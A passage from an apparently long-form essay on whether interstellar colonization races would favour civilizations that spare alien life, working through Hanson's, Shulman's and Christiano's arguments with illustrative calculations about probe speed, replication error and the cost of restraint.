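In their 2021 paper, Hanson and his colleagues expect dominant civilizations to expand at close to the maximum possible speed, avoid dying out, visibly transform everything they hold, and prevent new civilizations from arising there. Critics accept that cosmic selection would favour the first two properties, since slower or shorter-lived civilizations would fill much smaller volumes unless they were far more numerous. But they argue that selection needn't favour the other two.

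Building huge structures takes time, so it could slow the expansion of a civilization whose probes run on nuclear fuel they can gather anywhere. Visible construction also shows other civilizations that a place is rich and that its owner may not share. When two expanding civilizations meet, both can gain by coexisting, so the critics conjecture that the most successful expanders would plan for coexistence from the start. These expanders might even welcome new civilizations, because those civilizations could have found different solutions to the same problems.

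This would be good for alien life, since a civilization that changes little probably won't destroy much. The benefit to microbes is indirect, though, because even an inconspicuous mining operation could sterilize an ocean.

The critics admit that their reasons are speculative, but they think the reasons on the other side are equally so. Each additional property that Hanson's scenario requires makes it less probable, and nobody has demonstrated that interstellar travel is possible. We have clear evidence of only one intelligent civilization, our own. They conclude that any confidence about the future of life in the universe is misplaced. Buhler's thesis deserves the same caution, because even if it is right about which values would win the race, the race may never take place.

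### Caring without paying for it

So far, the factions that care about alien life have also been reluctant to expand. But a religious movement might believe both that it must carry life to every star and that every living planet is sacred. Suppose it puts 30 per cent of its resources into probes and loses a tenth of that to surveys and detours, leaving 27 per cent. The company puts in 10 per cent and loses nothing to caution. The movement expands almost three times as much, even though it cares far more about microbes.

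Concern for life might even motivate a movement to expand into space. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* lists scientific observation and "cosmic ecology" among the reasons a minority might send probes when most people would rather not. It argues that such a civilization could operate at low power, use small fractions of local resources and avoid biospheres. The movement could have all the ambition that succeeds under Buhler's thesis, and its restraint could be only a small handicap.

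A rich state that cares about neither expansion nor alien life would have no handicap in a race to colonize space, but it would also have no reason to go, because indifference to alien life doesn't make anyone expand. It would stay home and do alien microbes no harm. If fear of its rivals eventually pushed it into space, it would settle carelessly, but it would also be easy to bargain with, because it would have no objection to sparing a planet in exchange for something it wanted.

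Caution is a handicap only when it slows expansion. A faction that values alien life and can protect it with little loss of growth will beat a careless faction that has little desire to expand. But it will fall behind a rival that is equally keen to expand and doesn't stop to look for life. If caution reduced its growth by a tenth at every hop, it would hold less than half as many systems as that rival after seven hops. Selection removes the less eager factions early because they lose by the widest margin, so a long race tends to end as a contest between factions that are all keen to expand. By then, the growth lost to caution may be the main difference left between them.

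### Can selection favour cooperation?

Vallstrom (2024) argues in *Cooperative Evolutionary Pressure and Diminishing Returns Might Explain the Fermi Paradox* that it often does. (The Fermi paradox, Hanson's starting point, is the puzzle of why we see no aliens.) Suppose four foragers search separate patches of land. By luck, two bring back large hauls and two find nothing. One of the lucky foragers shares with a hungry neighbour, who survives. The other keeps everything, and that neighbour dies. When the luck turns, the surviving neighbour feeds the forager who shared, and the one who kept everything starves.

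The lucky foragers lose little by sharing because they already have more than they need. Vallstrom cites research in which life satisfaction rises roughly with the logarithm of income, so each doubling of income adds about the same amount of satisfaction. On this view, richer societies should cooperate more, evolving AI systems would face similar pressures, and very old societies would gain little from taking a whole galaxy.

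The experiments Vallstrom cites had mixed results. In an ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split some money, and the other can accept the split or reject it, which leaves both with nothing. People reject unfair offers less often when there is more money at stake. But some of the same experiments found that proposers offered a smaller share of larger sums, and in others people became less reluctant to lie as the rewards grew. These last two findings suggest that restraint could weaken when the prize is a star system.

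The argument also applies best to people who want comfortable lives. It applies poorly to Hanson's frontier colonies, because they always have a use for more material.

The foragers cooperate because they meet again and can return favours. Other factions could do that, and so could an alien civilization with something to trade, but microbes can't. Some people argue instead that long-term expansion needs a steady supply of new knowledge, which only tolerant, self-critical societies can produce. They think such societies would also correct their moral mistakes, which in principle would include mistreating microbes. But the societies that have been best at science so far also run factory farms, so they can evidently leave some moral mistakes uncorrected for a long time.

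Vallstrom also suggests how cooperation could help life that can't reciprocate. People who give up things that harm others signal that they are considerate and therefore good partners, which is easier when the sacrifice is small. The state might leave a living planet alone partly to convince the company that it keeps its promises. That would work best early in the race and close to home, while the company can still see what the state does and has other deals to offer in return.

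## The case that restrained factions can keep up

Hanson and Buhler both expect factions that care about anything besides expansion to lose ground to factions that don't. In 2012 Carl Shulman, whom Buhler cites, tried to estimate how much they would lose and concluded that it could be almost nothing. He imagined two civilizations that start colonizing at about the same time, close together, in an otherwise empty universe. The Eudaimonians want to fill star systems with people who lead rich, happy lives, while the Locusts only want to spread as fast as possible.

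The Eudaimonians can behave like Locusts until the race is over. Their probes fly at nearly the maximum speed, build more probes wherever they land, and start creating happy people only after reaching the most distant galaxies they can. Until then, a Eudaimonian probe differs from a Locust probe only in carrying instructions for what to do at the end.

Those instructions would weigh very little. Any probe needs a huge library of software, star maps and engineering knowledge, perhaps many exabytes (billions of gigabytes), and Shulman guesses that the extra instructions would add about a billionth to it. The library is a small part of a craft that also carries engines, fuel, shielding and a factory, so the extra load might slow the probe by one part in a trillion. By the time the Locusts had travelled 10 billion light-years, the Eudaimonians would be 0.01 light-years behind, which is less than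 four light-days and would matter less than a collision with a meteorite.

These figures are guesses, but the argument holds even if they are far off. Armstrong and Sandberg expect the data for a 30-gram replicator to weigh a few grams. If a tenth of the weight is data and extra weight slows a probe in proportion, the lag over 10 billion light-years grows to about one light-year. Even if Shulman were wrong by a factor of a million, the Eudaimonians would trail by 10,000 light-years, about a tenth of the width of the Milky Way.

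### Why the lag stays small

In Hanson's model, any difference in speed decides the race if the race lasts long enough. Shulman replies that it can't last that long, because the expansion of the universe puts most galaxies out of reach. Ord puts the limit at 16.5 billion light-years, and over that distance a lag of one part in a trillion grows to only about six days' travel at light speed. Without that limit, the same lag would leave the Eudaimonians a trillion light-years behind after a trillion trillion light-years, and the Locusts would have closed in around them and taken nearly everything.

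Burning resources for speed also pays less as space fills up. Suppose a colony could use up a whole planet to make its descendants 1 per cent faster. With 10 billion light-years left to cover, that buys a lead of 100 million light-years. With 1,000 light-years left, it buys a lead of 10, which might mean one or two extra stars. At the last star it buys nothing, so the Eudaimonians can ease off well before the end. (How much both sides would burn by then is a separate dispute.)

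Shulman doesn't discuss alien life, but the same reasoning suggests it would be most at risk early in the race and close to home. A colony's speed affects the most territory at that point, so the pressure to strip a planet is strongest. The first living planets we find would probably be among those in most danger.

### Would the probes stay faithful?

Shulman's plan fails if the probes lose their instructions along the way. Animals evolve partly because they copy their genes imperfectly, but a computer can keep several copies of the same instruction, compare them and repair any that differ. Suppose each copy has a one-in-a-million chance of suffering a particular error on a given trip. If a probe carries three copies and goes with the majority, it gets the instruction wrong on about three trips in a trillion. With five copies, it gets the instruction wrong on about one trip in 100 million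 billion.

A faction that wanted a probe at every star in our galaxy would need about 100 billion replications. The chance of at least one such mistake somewhere in the galaxy would be roughly 26 per cent with three copies and about one in a million with five. *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth* compares this with cell division in humans. A human lifetime involves about 10,000 trillion cell divisions, 100,000 times the number of replications, yet plenty of people never get cancer. The physicist Frank Tipler had suggested designing probes so that any faulty copy would never start working.

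The comparison with cancer slightly understates the danger of rogue probes, because an immune system can kill a rogue cell, while there may be nobody within light-years of a rogue probe to destroy it. But a rogue probe has to stop and build like all the others. Unless it is faster, it can't overtake the faithful probes, and its descendants can settle only the part of the frontier ahead of them.

*Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* recommends combining error correction with a cap on the number of generations, like the limit on how often many human cells can divide. A cap would leave little time for drift to build up. But a faction that capped its probes at ten generations would have to be sure that ten were enough, because its rivals' probes would keep replicating. Neither measure would stop people from changing the instructions on purpose.

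Kowald (2016) points out in *Why is there no von Neumann probe on Ceres?* that machines cut, weigh and weld with limited accuracy, so even a probe with perfect software can build a slightly worse probe, which then builds a worse one. Kowald's toy model sets a probe's quality after n generations at S = qⁿ, where q is below 1. Building the next generation takes time k/(S − D), where k scales the build time and D is the quality at which building stops.

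Kowald then assumes that each generation of probes loses 5 per cent of its quality, that probes stop building copies when quality falls to 10 per cent of the original, and that stars are 5 light-years apart. The probes travel at 1 per cent of light speed and take 500 years to build the first new generation. They cover the first 100 light-years in 29,000 years, but the next 100 take another 114,000. They never get beyond 225 light-years.

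Living cells avoid this outcome because they work accurately enough for their errors to level off. Kowald accepts that probes could do the same, but objects that nobody would make them that accurate. Builders who live for a few thousand years at most want quick results from nearby stars, and they can get them sooner with less accurate probes. That seems reasonable for explorers, but Eudaimonians want to reach the farthest galaxies, so they would have good reason to build accurate probes.

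Worn hardware may endanger alien microbes more than corrupted software does. A probe could inherit a perfect copy of the order to spare living planets and a life detector that stopped working generations ago. A broken engine ends a lineage of probes, but a broken life detector doesn't slow its spread. A careful faction could forbid its probes to copy themselves until their detectors pass a test, but each failed test would slow its expansion somewhat.

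### How many hops?

These errors matter less if there are few generations of probes. Armstrong and Sandberg's scheme needs only two or three, because a probe can reach a distant galaxy almost as easily as a near one by coasting for longer, and zigzagging from star to star wastes time. Ord also thinks that settling a whole galaxy in one or two hops is probably possible, and more efficient than making many short ones.

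After two hops, a probe that lost 5 per cent of its quality on each hop would retain about 90 per cent of its original quality. With so few hops, a company that grew slightly faster than the state would also have little chance to pull ahead.

Whether probes can make such long trips depends mostly on how often they fail. In the earlier toy example of Hanson's model, half of a colony's probes fail over every 5 light-years. To get one across 1,000 light-years, the colony would have to launch more probes than there are atoms in the Sun. Armstrong and Sandberg think the space between galaxies is so empty that 40 probes per galaxy would be enough, even at 99 per cent of light speed.

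Ord is less confident about hops between galaxies, and the dust there shows why. In Armstrong and Sandberg's formula, the number of probes needed for one to arrive is exp(dAρ), where d is the distance, A the probe's cross-section and ρ the density of dangerous grains. At the longest range, the formula gives about 31, which they round up to 40. With ten times as much dust, the exponent would be ten times as large, and the number would rise to about 700 trillion per galaxy. Probes making the trip in ten legs would still need only about 31 per leg. Thicker dust would therefore push everyone towards shorter hops, as in Hanson's model, although ten hops is still far fewer than the 2,000 or so that the toy colony would need just to cross the Milky Way.

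A race also rewards speed, and the design with few hops wasn't built for a race. According to *Space races*, a follow-up to the 2013 paper, the original model was meant only to prove that expansion on this scale is physically possible. The blog post *Relativistic Colonization* describes a possibly faster method. A probe that coasts to a galaxy and lands must then send out a second wave, which takes tens of thousands of years to cross a galaxy like ours. A probe that gathered material and copied itself in flight could arrive as a swarm and settle the whole galaxy at once. Even if the coasting probe landed at the centre 20,000 years earlier, its second wave would hold at most 16 per cent of the disc when the swarm arrived.

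If that method works, the winners would go through many generations in flight, giving selection plenty of time to act. One commenter objects that a moving probe must either accelerate everything it picks up to its own speed or stop to collect it, and both take a huge amount of energy. The blogger accepts that probes might have to stop, but expects them to do so rarely. Rare stops would mean fewer generations and less selection, so the objection helps the case for restraint. But the assumption of few hops depends on the reliability of engines and shields that nobody has built yet.

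### Patience

Hanson replied to Shulman that the plan could work for a faction that controls a large share of the frontier at the start. The faction would have to compete as hard as everyone else, and use its territory for other things only once that territory was too far behind the frontier to matter. Hanson thought that would take a lot of foresight and self-control. Shulman answered that programming self-control into a probe is a different problem from finding a human with that much patience.

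This seems right but incomplete. An intent-aligned AI will wait a billion years if its builders want it to, but somebody has to decide whose wishes count by then. Shulman suggests that probes could either carry their final goals with them or obey orders sent later. Fixed goals can't drift or improve. Later orders can reflect what people have learned, but the people sending them may no longer care about the original project.

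The patient faction also has to hold what it claims until the time comes to use it. That requires defence dominance, meaning that holding a settled system takes far fewer resources than capturing it. Hanson makes much the same assumption in his 2008 chapter, so the two sides don't disagree here. If both are wrong, the Eudaimonians would have to keep putting resources into weapons after the race ended, and might never create the happy people they want.

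Shulman also expects Locusts to have trouble finding backers, because hardly anyone gets excited about machines that do nothing but multiply. Probes that could defend their makers or send back knowledge would attract backers more easily. This is a fair point about pure Locusts, but the company in the opening example wants iron, and plenty of investors would back that.

### What can't wait

The state can't put off sparing living planets in the same way, because orders sent after its probes could arrive when the planets were already dead.

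A rule to spare living planets takes up no more storage than a rule to make people happy. But Shulman's figure of a trillionth covers only the weight of the instructions, and a faction that spares living planets also gives up time or material while the race is still on.

The state could try to make the loss reversible. If a probe noticed the microbes before it started digging, and they had something like genomes, it could read the genomes so that someone could try to rebuild the microbes later. By Armstrong and Sandberg's figures, a gram of DNA holds over 100 exabytes, enough to record about 100 trillion genomes the size of a typical bacterium's. A record like this would be much better than nothing, but a list of genes leaves out the living cells that read them and the ocean the microbes lived in, so whoever rebuilt the microbes would have to guess at most of what made them a biosphere.

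Even if the state keeps up with the company and ends up with half the stars, its restraint won't protect the living planets in the company's half, which would be about half of all living planets. Shulman similarly says that an even split of the reachable universe with the Locusts could be half as good as a Eudaimonian monopoly, if neither side wasted anything.

### Copying a rival's strategy

Shulman's plan is an example of a more general idea that the AI researcher Paul Christiano discusses in *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019). The hope is that people with good values can copy whatever strategy makes their rivals grow. If they can, a faction that starts with 30 per cent of the resources should end up with about 30 per cent. The name comes from games such as Hex, where the second player can't have a winning strategy because the first player could steal it. Christiano proposed the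 assumption hesitantly and discussed many ways it could fail.

Much of what makes a faction grow is easy to copy. If the company builds a lighter engine or launches ten years sooner, the state can do the same. The state can also match the company's speed by skipping the search for life, but then it will be just as deadly to microbes. A strategy is hard for a faction to copy when it harms something that the faction cares about and its rival doesn't.

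Wei Dai has a different objection, which is that the assumption relies on the game being zero-sum, so that whatever one side loses the other gains. A race for territory looks nearly zero-sum, since each star goes to one faction or another. But the factions could also fight a war that ruined part of the territory for both, and then the one that minds ruin less has an advantage. Dai illustrates this with a small game, here with the state and the company as its players:

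| Outcome | Value to the state | Value to the company |
|---|---|---|
| The state wins | 3 | 0 |
| The company wins | 2 | 3 |
| Both lose | 0 | 0 |

The state moves first. It can surrender, pass, or press a button that gives it a 60 per cent chance of winning and a 40 per cent chance of ruining everything for both. If the state passes, the company gets the same choices. If both pass, each has an even chance of winning.

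If the company gets its turn, it can expect 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 from pressing the button and 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 from passing, so it presses. The state can predict this. It can expect 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 if it passes and 1.8 if it presses the button itself, but it gets 2 if it surrenders. It therefore surrenders, and the company wins everything without either side pressing the button.

The state had the same button as the company and moved first. It lost because it would much rather see the company win than see everything ruined, while the company considers losing as bad as ruin. If the state valued the company's victory at less than 1.8, it would press the button instead. So the more good a faction sees in its rival's success, the easier it is to coerce.

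### Alien life as a hostage

Alien life could easily take the place of the button in Dai's game, which has no aliens. Suppose the company reaches a living planet first and threatens to sterilize its oceans unless the state hands over ten nearby systems. The company would lose very little by carrying out the threat. The state can't make the same threat in return, because the company doesn't care what happens to microbes.

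The earlier made-up example counted each system as a gain of 1 and each destroyed living planet as a loss of 50. On those figures, the state should be willing to give up as many as 49 systems to save one planet, if it believed the company was serious and wouldn't come back for more. That would make living planets valuable even to people who don't care about alien life. Once the company knew how much the state would give up, it would have a reason to look for living planets and reach them first.

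The state could always refuse to give in to threats. If it built that refusal into its AI, and the company could verify this, the company would gain nothing by making threats. But if the company had doubts, it might sterilize one or two planets to test whether the state would give in. The state could also hide how much it cares about alien life, though that would be difficult while its probes stopped at every star to look for life.

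Distance limits this kind of bargaining. A threat over a planet 1,000 light-years from the state's capital would take 1,000 years to arrive, and the reply would take just as long. The two factions' AIs would have to settle the matter there, using whatever instructions they had brought.

Some of these deals would benefit everyone, including the microbes. If the company only wants iron, the state could offer it an asteroid in exchange for the planet. This is ordinary trade, not hostage-taking, because the company would have mined the planet anyway. But the state's AI may not be able to tell what the company would otherwise have done. If it has orders never to give in to threats, it might turn down an honest offer, and the company would then mine a planet that the state could have saved by giving up an asteroid.

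## What sparing inhabited systems costs in a race

Even if the company never made a threat, the state would fall behind because it gave up time and material to spare living planets.

The figures below are illustrations, not published estimates. They reuse the toy colony from the discussion of Hanson's model, whose descendants advance 50 light-years every 120 years and cross the Milky Way in 2,000 hops and 240,000 years. In this example, the company expands this way, and the state does the same with some form of restraint added.

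### The price of each kind of restraint

If the state leaves a tenth of every system untouched, each colony launches about 922 probes instead of 1,024. A frontier colony can hop only as far as one of its probes is likely to survive, so the state's hops get slightly shorter. Even halving the number of probes would shorten a hop by only 5 light-years. With 922 probes, the hop falls to about 49.2 light-years, and the state reaches the far side of the galaxy about 620 years after the company. If it left half of every system untouched, it would arrive about 4,400 years after the company.

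Inspecting each system for a year before building adds a year to every hop, or 2,000 years in total. The state could instead skip the inspections and leave about 28 per cent of every system untouched, with the same delay.

The state might also find life on arrival and leave. Hanson assumes that a probe has to commit to one star and is too weak to try another if that fails, so the state loses a probe each time this happens. If one system in 1,000 has life, the lost probes put the state only six years behind. Finding out which systems have life therefore sets the state back far more than sparing them does.

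| Illustrative form of restraint | Years behind the company after 100,000 light-years |
|---|---|
| Leave a tenth of every system untouched | 620 |
| Leave half of every system untouched | 4,400 |
| Inspect for a year at every stop | 2,000 |
| Abandon one system in 1,000 on arrival | 6 |
| Abandon one system in ten on arrival | 620 |
| Skip rare inhabited systems identified from afar | Almost none |
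| Inspect for a year after a single direct flight | 1 |

A colony loses little by skipping a system it has identified from afar as inhabited, because it can aim at a different star. There are well over a thousand star systems within 50 light-years of the Sun, so a colony in a similar neighbourhood would still have plenty of targets after skipping a few.

A delay of 620 years is only about a quarter of one per cent of the journey, but it gives the company a lot of time to settle the stars behind its frontier. In the toy model, a colony that switches to 25-light-year hops founds 32 new colonies every 70 years. At that rate, eight generations, or 560 years, would produce a trillion colonies, more than there are stars in the Milky Way, so the state would find hardly any good stars left.

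The delay builds up gradually, though. A state that inspects every system for a year falls a generation behind after about 6,000 light-years, and one that leaves a tenth of systems untouched does so after about 19,000. Over short distances, the two factions arrive at nearly the same time.

### When the price falls

If probes can fly straight to their destinations, as Armstrong and Sandberg propose, the state inspects once and loses one year. Longer flights also make lost time easier to recover. *Space races* shows that waiting d years to launch a probe at speed v₂ instead of v₁ gets it to a destination at distance L earlier when L(1/v₁ − 1/v₂) is greater than d. A probe crossing a billion light-years near light speed can make up a year by flying faster by about a billionth of light speed. On a 50-light-year trip, a probe in the toy model would have to fly about 1 per cent faster, and the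 company could speed up its probes too.

The order of work may matter as much as the number of hops. A probe could build its colony on an asteroid and launch the next generation from there, while a small lander examines the planets. The colony in the toy model takes ten years to grow, so a one-year inspection during that time would not delay the next launch. This wouldn't work if the colony needed material from the planets to grow, or if the life was in the asteroid.

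### How common are inhabited planets?

Astronomers know much more about how many planets might suit life than about how many have it. *Modeling the Impact of Unresolved Stellar Companions on Detection Sensitivity* (2026) estimates that for every 100 Sun-like stars, there are about 11 to 25 roughly Earth-sized planets in the habitable zone, the range of distances at which a planet could have liquid water on its surface. The estimate varies mainly with how wide a zone one counts and how many stars have companions that astronomers can't see separately.

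These figures extrapolate from planets that circle their stars in under 100 days. Bryson, Kunimoto and colleagues (2025), in *Why Estimating η⊕ is Difficult*, explain why that is risky and note that published estimates differ by more than a factor of ten. The data come from NASA's Kepler telescope, which watched the same stars for only about four years. Its electronics also produced false signals that repeated roughly every 372 days, close to the orbital period of a planet like Earth.

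Even under the high estimate, the delay from restraint would be tolerable. If 25 systems in 100 had life, and the state discovered this only on arrival and abandoned them all, it would finish about 1,700 years behind. That is still less than the delay from the one-year inspections.

How often life starts is far less certain. It appeared early on Earth, which suggests that it starts easily. But if evolution usually takes about 4 billion years to produce intelligent life, and Earth stays habitable for only 5 or 6 billion, we could hardly have evolved on a planet where life began late, even if life rarely starts.

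Kipping (2025), in *Strong Evidence That Abiogenesis Is a Rapid Process on Earth Analogs*, allows for this and still gets odds of about 13 to 1 that life starts quickly under Earth-like conditions. The estimate depends on the last common ancestor of all life today having lived 4.2 billion years ago. Using the oldest microfossils instead, which are 3.7 billion years old, lowers the odds to 3 to 1. Kipping also notes that Earth-like conditions could be rare.

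Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026), in *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, are more cautious. They assume life began half a billion years after Earth formed. If it had 10 billion years in which to begin, our evidence is, by their formula, only about seven times as probable under the best-fitting fast rate as under an extremely slow one. That won't persuade someone who thinks life could easily be a million times rarer than optimists hope. Our own existence adds little, since it rules out only rates so low that we wouldn't expect observers anywhere. *The Abiogenesis Timescale* (2025) disputes the last point, arguing that our existence can be evidence about how easily life starts if we ask how probable our existence was before life began.

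One living planet per galaxy and one per hundred stars both remain possible, and no survey has yet set an upper limit on how common life is. NASA's planned Habitable Worlds Observatory might set the first. According to *Habitable Worlds Observatory Living Worlds Working Group* (2026), if it looked at 25 promising planets and saw no sign of life, we could be 95 per cent confident that fewer than a tenth of such planets have observable life. Angerhausen, Balbi and colleagues (2025) calculate in *What if we find nothing?* that 99.9 per cent confidence would take about 80 planets, even if the telescope never missed or misread anything.

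If there were 25 planets per 100 Sun-like stars, the high estimate, and at most one in ten of these planets had observable life, then at most about 2.5 per cent of Sun-like stars would have a planet with observable life. Abandoning all of these systems on arrival would put the state about 150 years behind. But the one-in-ten limit wouldn't cover microbes that live under ice and leave no trace in the air.

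Civilizations are probably much rarer than microbes. *Does the Actuality of Life Favor Many Actual Histories?* (2026) argues that our failure to find signs of aliens is evidence mainly against widespread, detectable technology, and only indirectly against simple life.

### Can anyone recognize life from a distance?

The most disputed recent case is K2-18 b, a planet about two and a half times as wide as Earth and about 124 light-years away. In 2025 a Cambridge team led by Nikku Madhusudhan reported tentative signs of dimethyl sulfide, a gas that on Earth comes mostly from marine plankton.

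Stevenson, Lustig-Yaeger and colleagues (2025), in *K2-18b Does Not Meet The Standards of Evidence For Life*, reanalysed the same James Webb telescope observations and found that the result depended heavily on how they grouped the wavelengths. With the grouping they considered most reliable, 87.5 per cent of their analyses did not favour the gas or its close relative. *Three outstanding physical questions for K2-18 b and other temperate sub-Neptunes* (2026) describes several rival explanations, including simple hydrocarbons such as ethane and propyne.

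Binet, Madhusudhan and colleagues (2026) have since compared ten planets observed with the same instrument in *A Homogeneous Survey of JWST MIRI Transmission Spectra of 10 Exoplanets*. They find hints of complex molecules on K2-18 b and two similar planets but not on the other seven, which is some evidence against a fault in the instrument. They say more observations are needed to identify the molecules and to tell whether living things made them.

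Kipping (2026), in *The Catastrophic Consequences of Agnosticism for Life Searches and a Possible Workaround*, argues that any sign of life might also come from a lifeless process nobody has thought of, and that we don't know how often this happens. If astronomers account for this ignorance, a survey of 25 planets could never give strong evidence of life, and a survey that could might need 10,000 or more. Kipping's workaround is to compare two groups of planets, one much likelier to have life than the other, assuming that false alarms are equally common in both. With 24 planets, about a quarter of the possible outcomes would give strong evidence.

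A faction choosing where to send its probes has an easier task than an astronomer looking for life, because it can avoid a planet with possible signs of life without proving that anything lives there. If it avoids a lifeless planet by mistake, it gives up one system, but if it overlooks life, it could destroy it.

Hanson has a formula for colonists who have to guess which stars are already taken, and it works equally well for guessing which have life. Let p be the share of systems with life, h the share of those that a telescope flags correctly, and a the share of lifeless systems that it flags by mistake. The odds that an unflagged system has life are

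(1 − h)/(1 − a) × p/(1 − p).

If one system in 1,000 has life, and the telescope detects half of these and wrongly flags a tenth of the lifeless ones, about one unflagged system in 1,800 has life. In a galaxy of 100 billion stars, the state would fail to flag about 50 million inhabited systems. Skipping lifeless systems flagged by mistake would barely slow its expansion, but it would eventually hold about a tenth fewer systems.

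### Would a year on the spot be enough?

A probe in orbit or on the ground can detect much more than a telescope, but its findings can still be disputed. Stevenson and colleagues list the Viking landers' 1976 tests for microbes on Mars among the claims that later work contradicted or that scientists still debate. More recently, researchers reported minerals and organic matter in Mars's Jezero Crater that could be consistent with microbial activity. According to *Proto-Biosignatures and Planetary Geochemical Metabolism*, researchers should evaluate the nonliving processes that might have produced them before inferring life.

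Astrobiologists have agreed on five questions to ask about any claim of this kind:

- Is the signal real?
- Could something else have produced the same signal?
- Could a lifeless process explain what was found?
- Would life plausibly produce it in that environment?
- Does any independent evidence point the same way?

A probe's AI would have to answer these questions alone. One year for an inspection looks optimistic, given that half a century of exploring Mars has not settled whether it has life. If an inspection took ten years and had to be finished before any building began, the state would finish 20,000 years behind.

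A blanket rule might work better than inspections. The state could order its probes to leave alone every planet and moon that might have liquid water, without checking for life. This would slow the toy colony less than a one-year inspection would, as long as these worlds contained less than about 28 per cent of the material the probes could use. It would also protect microbes that nobody ever finds. If the probes get most of their material from asteroids, the rule might slow the colony very little.

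### A skipped system is open to the next faction

None of this protects a planet from the company, which can still land wherever the state has moved on.

Suppose that nine in ten of the galaxy's probes belong to careful factions, and that ten probes reach an inhabited system over time. If the careful ones leave as soon as they find life, the planet is safe only if all ten are careful. The chance of that is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 per cent. After 50 arrivals, it is about half of one per cent.

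The first careful probe could instead stay and guard the planet. If first claims hold, which is disputed, only the first arrival matters, and the planet survives 90 per cent of the time. More generally, if factions arrive in proportion to their numbers of probes, careful factions with a share q of the probes protect about a share q of inhabited systems. A guarding faction with a tenth of the probes would save about one living planet in ten without anyone's cooperation. If it only skipped living planets, it would save almost none that the others wanted.

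The number of living planets spared depends on the share of systems that careful factions reach first, and delays reduce that share. If the state stops for a year to inspect each system before building, it might launch as many probes as the company and still arrive second almost everywhere beyond the first 6,000 light-years. Its inspections would then leave more living planets to the company. It would do better to claim each system quickly, grow on the asteroids, and inspect the planets before touching them.

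A state that guards an inhabited system can still use its lifeless bodies. If using only those bodies halved the number of probes launched from one system in 1,000, it would delay the state by only about three years over the whole galaxy.

The state can also beat its share by heading for living planets first. Let d be the share of inhabited systems that it can identify from afar, and s its chance of getting to one of those first. It then protects

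d × s + (1 − d) × q.

If a colonizer that spares inhabited systems has 30 per cent of the probes, can identify half of those systems, and has a 90 per cent chance of reaching each identified one first, it would protect 60 per cent of inhabited systems instead of 30.

*Space races* gives some reason to think a weaker faction could do this by launching fewer but faster probes at a few chosen targets. A richer rival that found out could copy the move and still win, but it would have to give up some other targets, at least at first. The company would have little reason to do that for an ordinary lump of iron. The danger is that a fleet heading straight for living planets would show the company where they are, which would help it if it wanted a hostage.

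A state guarding a living planet also lacks one of the usual defences, the threat to destroy what it holds. *Space races* treats claims as secure partly because a defender can destroy its resources rather than surrender them, so an invader that wants only resources would lose by attacking. The state can threaten to wreck its own asteroid mines, but threatening to wreck the planet would defeat the purpose of guarding it.

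### Microbes and civilizations

Microbes under ice would be hard to protect in this way, because the state wouldn't know which planets to skip or race towards. Even where it arrived first, it would protect only the microbes its landers detected. If it had 30 per cent of the probes and its landers detected half of the microbes, it would save about 15 per cent of such planets. The blanket rule would raise this to 30 per cent, since it protects microbes whether or not anybody detects them. More would survive if the company, in its hurry, ignored large planets anyway.

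A civilization with radio would be easier to find, so the state would have a good chance of getting there first. The civilization might also be able to fight. If it could damage a few probes, the company would do better to choose one of the many empty systems nearby, and the civilization would be spared even if the company showed no restraint. A civilization too weak to fight back would not have this protection. The company might even attack it early because it could grow into a rival, which microbes are very unlikely to do during the race.

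A guard might not be welcome either. The people it came to protect would see foreign machines taking over asteroids that they might have wanted. They would also have changed by the time it arrived. A colony 50 light-years away would have heard Earth's first radio broadcasts, from the 1920s, in the 1970s. A probe launched then at half the speed of light would settle in our solar system around 2080, allowing ten years for landing. We might be able to shoot at it by then, and we would have no easy way to tell whether it had come to mine the Earth or to guard it.

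## Whether racing uses up most of what is claimed

Hanson's phrase "burning the cosmic commons" suggests that colonists in a race would leave little behind. If using more resources always wins a faction more, it has a reason to use up every inhabited system, and it loses ground to its rivals if it leaves one alone. But if the returns fall off quickly, most of what a faction owns won't help it win the race, and it gives up little by leaving some of it alone. Applying research on waste in races to living planets is again an inference.

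### What speed costs

In 2018 Sandberg worked out in *Space races* how much speed a technologically mature civilization could buy, assuming it could turn matter into energy with no losses. Suppose a faction sets aside some mass for a launch, builds probes from a fraction f of it, and converts the rest into energy to push them. Relativity sets the price through a factor called gamma (γ), which is 1 for an object at rest, 2 at 87 per cent of light speed, and grows without limit as the object nears light speed. Each kilogram of probe needs the energy of γ − 1 kilograms of matter. Setting the energy needed equal to the energy available gives γ = 1/f, and so a speed of

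v = c√(1 − f²).

Burning a tenth of the mass gets the probes to 44 per cent of light speed, burning half gets them to 87 per cent, and burning nine-tenths gets them to 99.5 per cent. The first tenth adds more speed than the next four-tenths.

Suppose the state and the company launch identical probes toward the far side of the Milky Way, 100,000 light-years away. The state has a fifth less energy than the company because it left some systems alone. The delays below follow from the formula for gamma, applied to this hypothetical case.

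| Speed of the company's probes (share of light speed) | Matter the company converts per kilogram of probe | Delay before the state's probes arrive |
|---|---|---|
| 87 per cent | 1 kg | 4,800 years |
| 99.5 per cent | 9 kg | 250 years |
| 99.98 per cent | 49 kg | 11 years |

The missing fifth matters less the faster everyone goes. The state could still lose a star because of an 11-year delay, but it could also lose one by launching late.

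Probes also have to stop when they arrive. According to *Space races*, a craft with a perfect engine must set out with 3.7 times the mass of its payload to brake from 87 per cent of light speed, and about 20 times to brake from 99.5 per cent. Real engines would need much more. By the same formula, a fusion rocket carrying a 30-gram payload would weigh about two tons for the lower speed and about 2.5 million tons for the higher one. A magnetic sail that brakes against the gas between the stars could avoid much of this extra mass.

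Dust also limits how fast a probe can safely travel. A grain weighing 2.5 millionths of a gram could break every bond in a 30-gram probe as strong as diamond if they collided at more than about 13 per cent of light speed. A 30-kilogram probe could survive the same collision at up to 99.5 per cent. Most grains are far smaller, but Sandberg notes that large ones may be more common than astronomers used to think. A faction could build heavier, better shielded probes, so dust alone doesn't stop it from spending more.

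Heat probably limits how fast a probe can travel. The thin gas between the stars hits a fast probe like a beam of protons. At 87 per cent of light speed, it delivers about 46 kilowatts to each square metre, more than 30 times the strength of sunlight at Earth. A cube one metre across would reach the melting point of iron at about 99.7 per cent of light speed, while a thin rod of the same length could reach about 99.995 per cent before getting that hot. Unless engineers find something tougher than ordinary matter, a faction whose probes reach their limit can't make them go faster by burning more resources.

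### What a rich faction would burn

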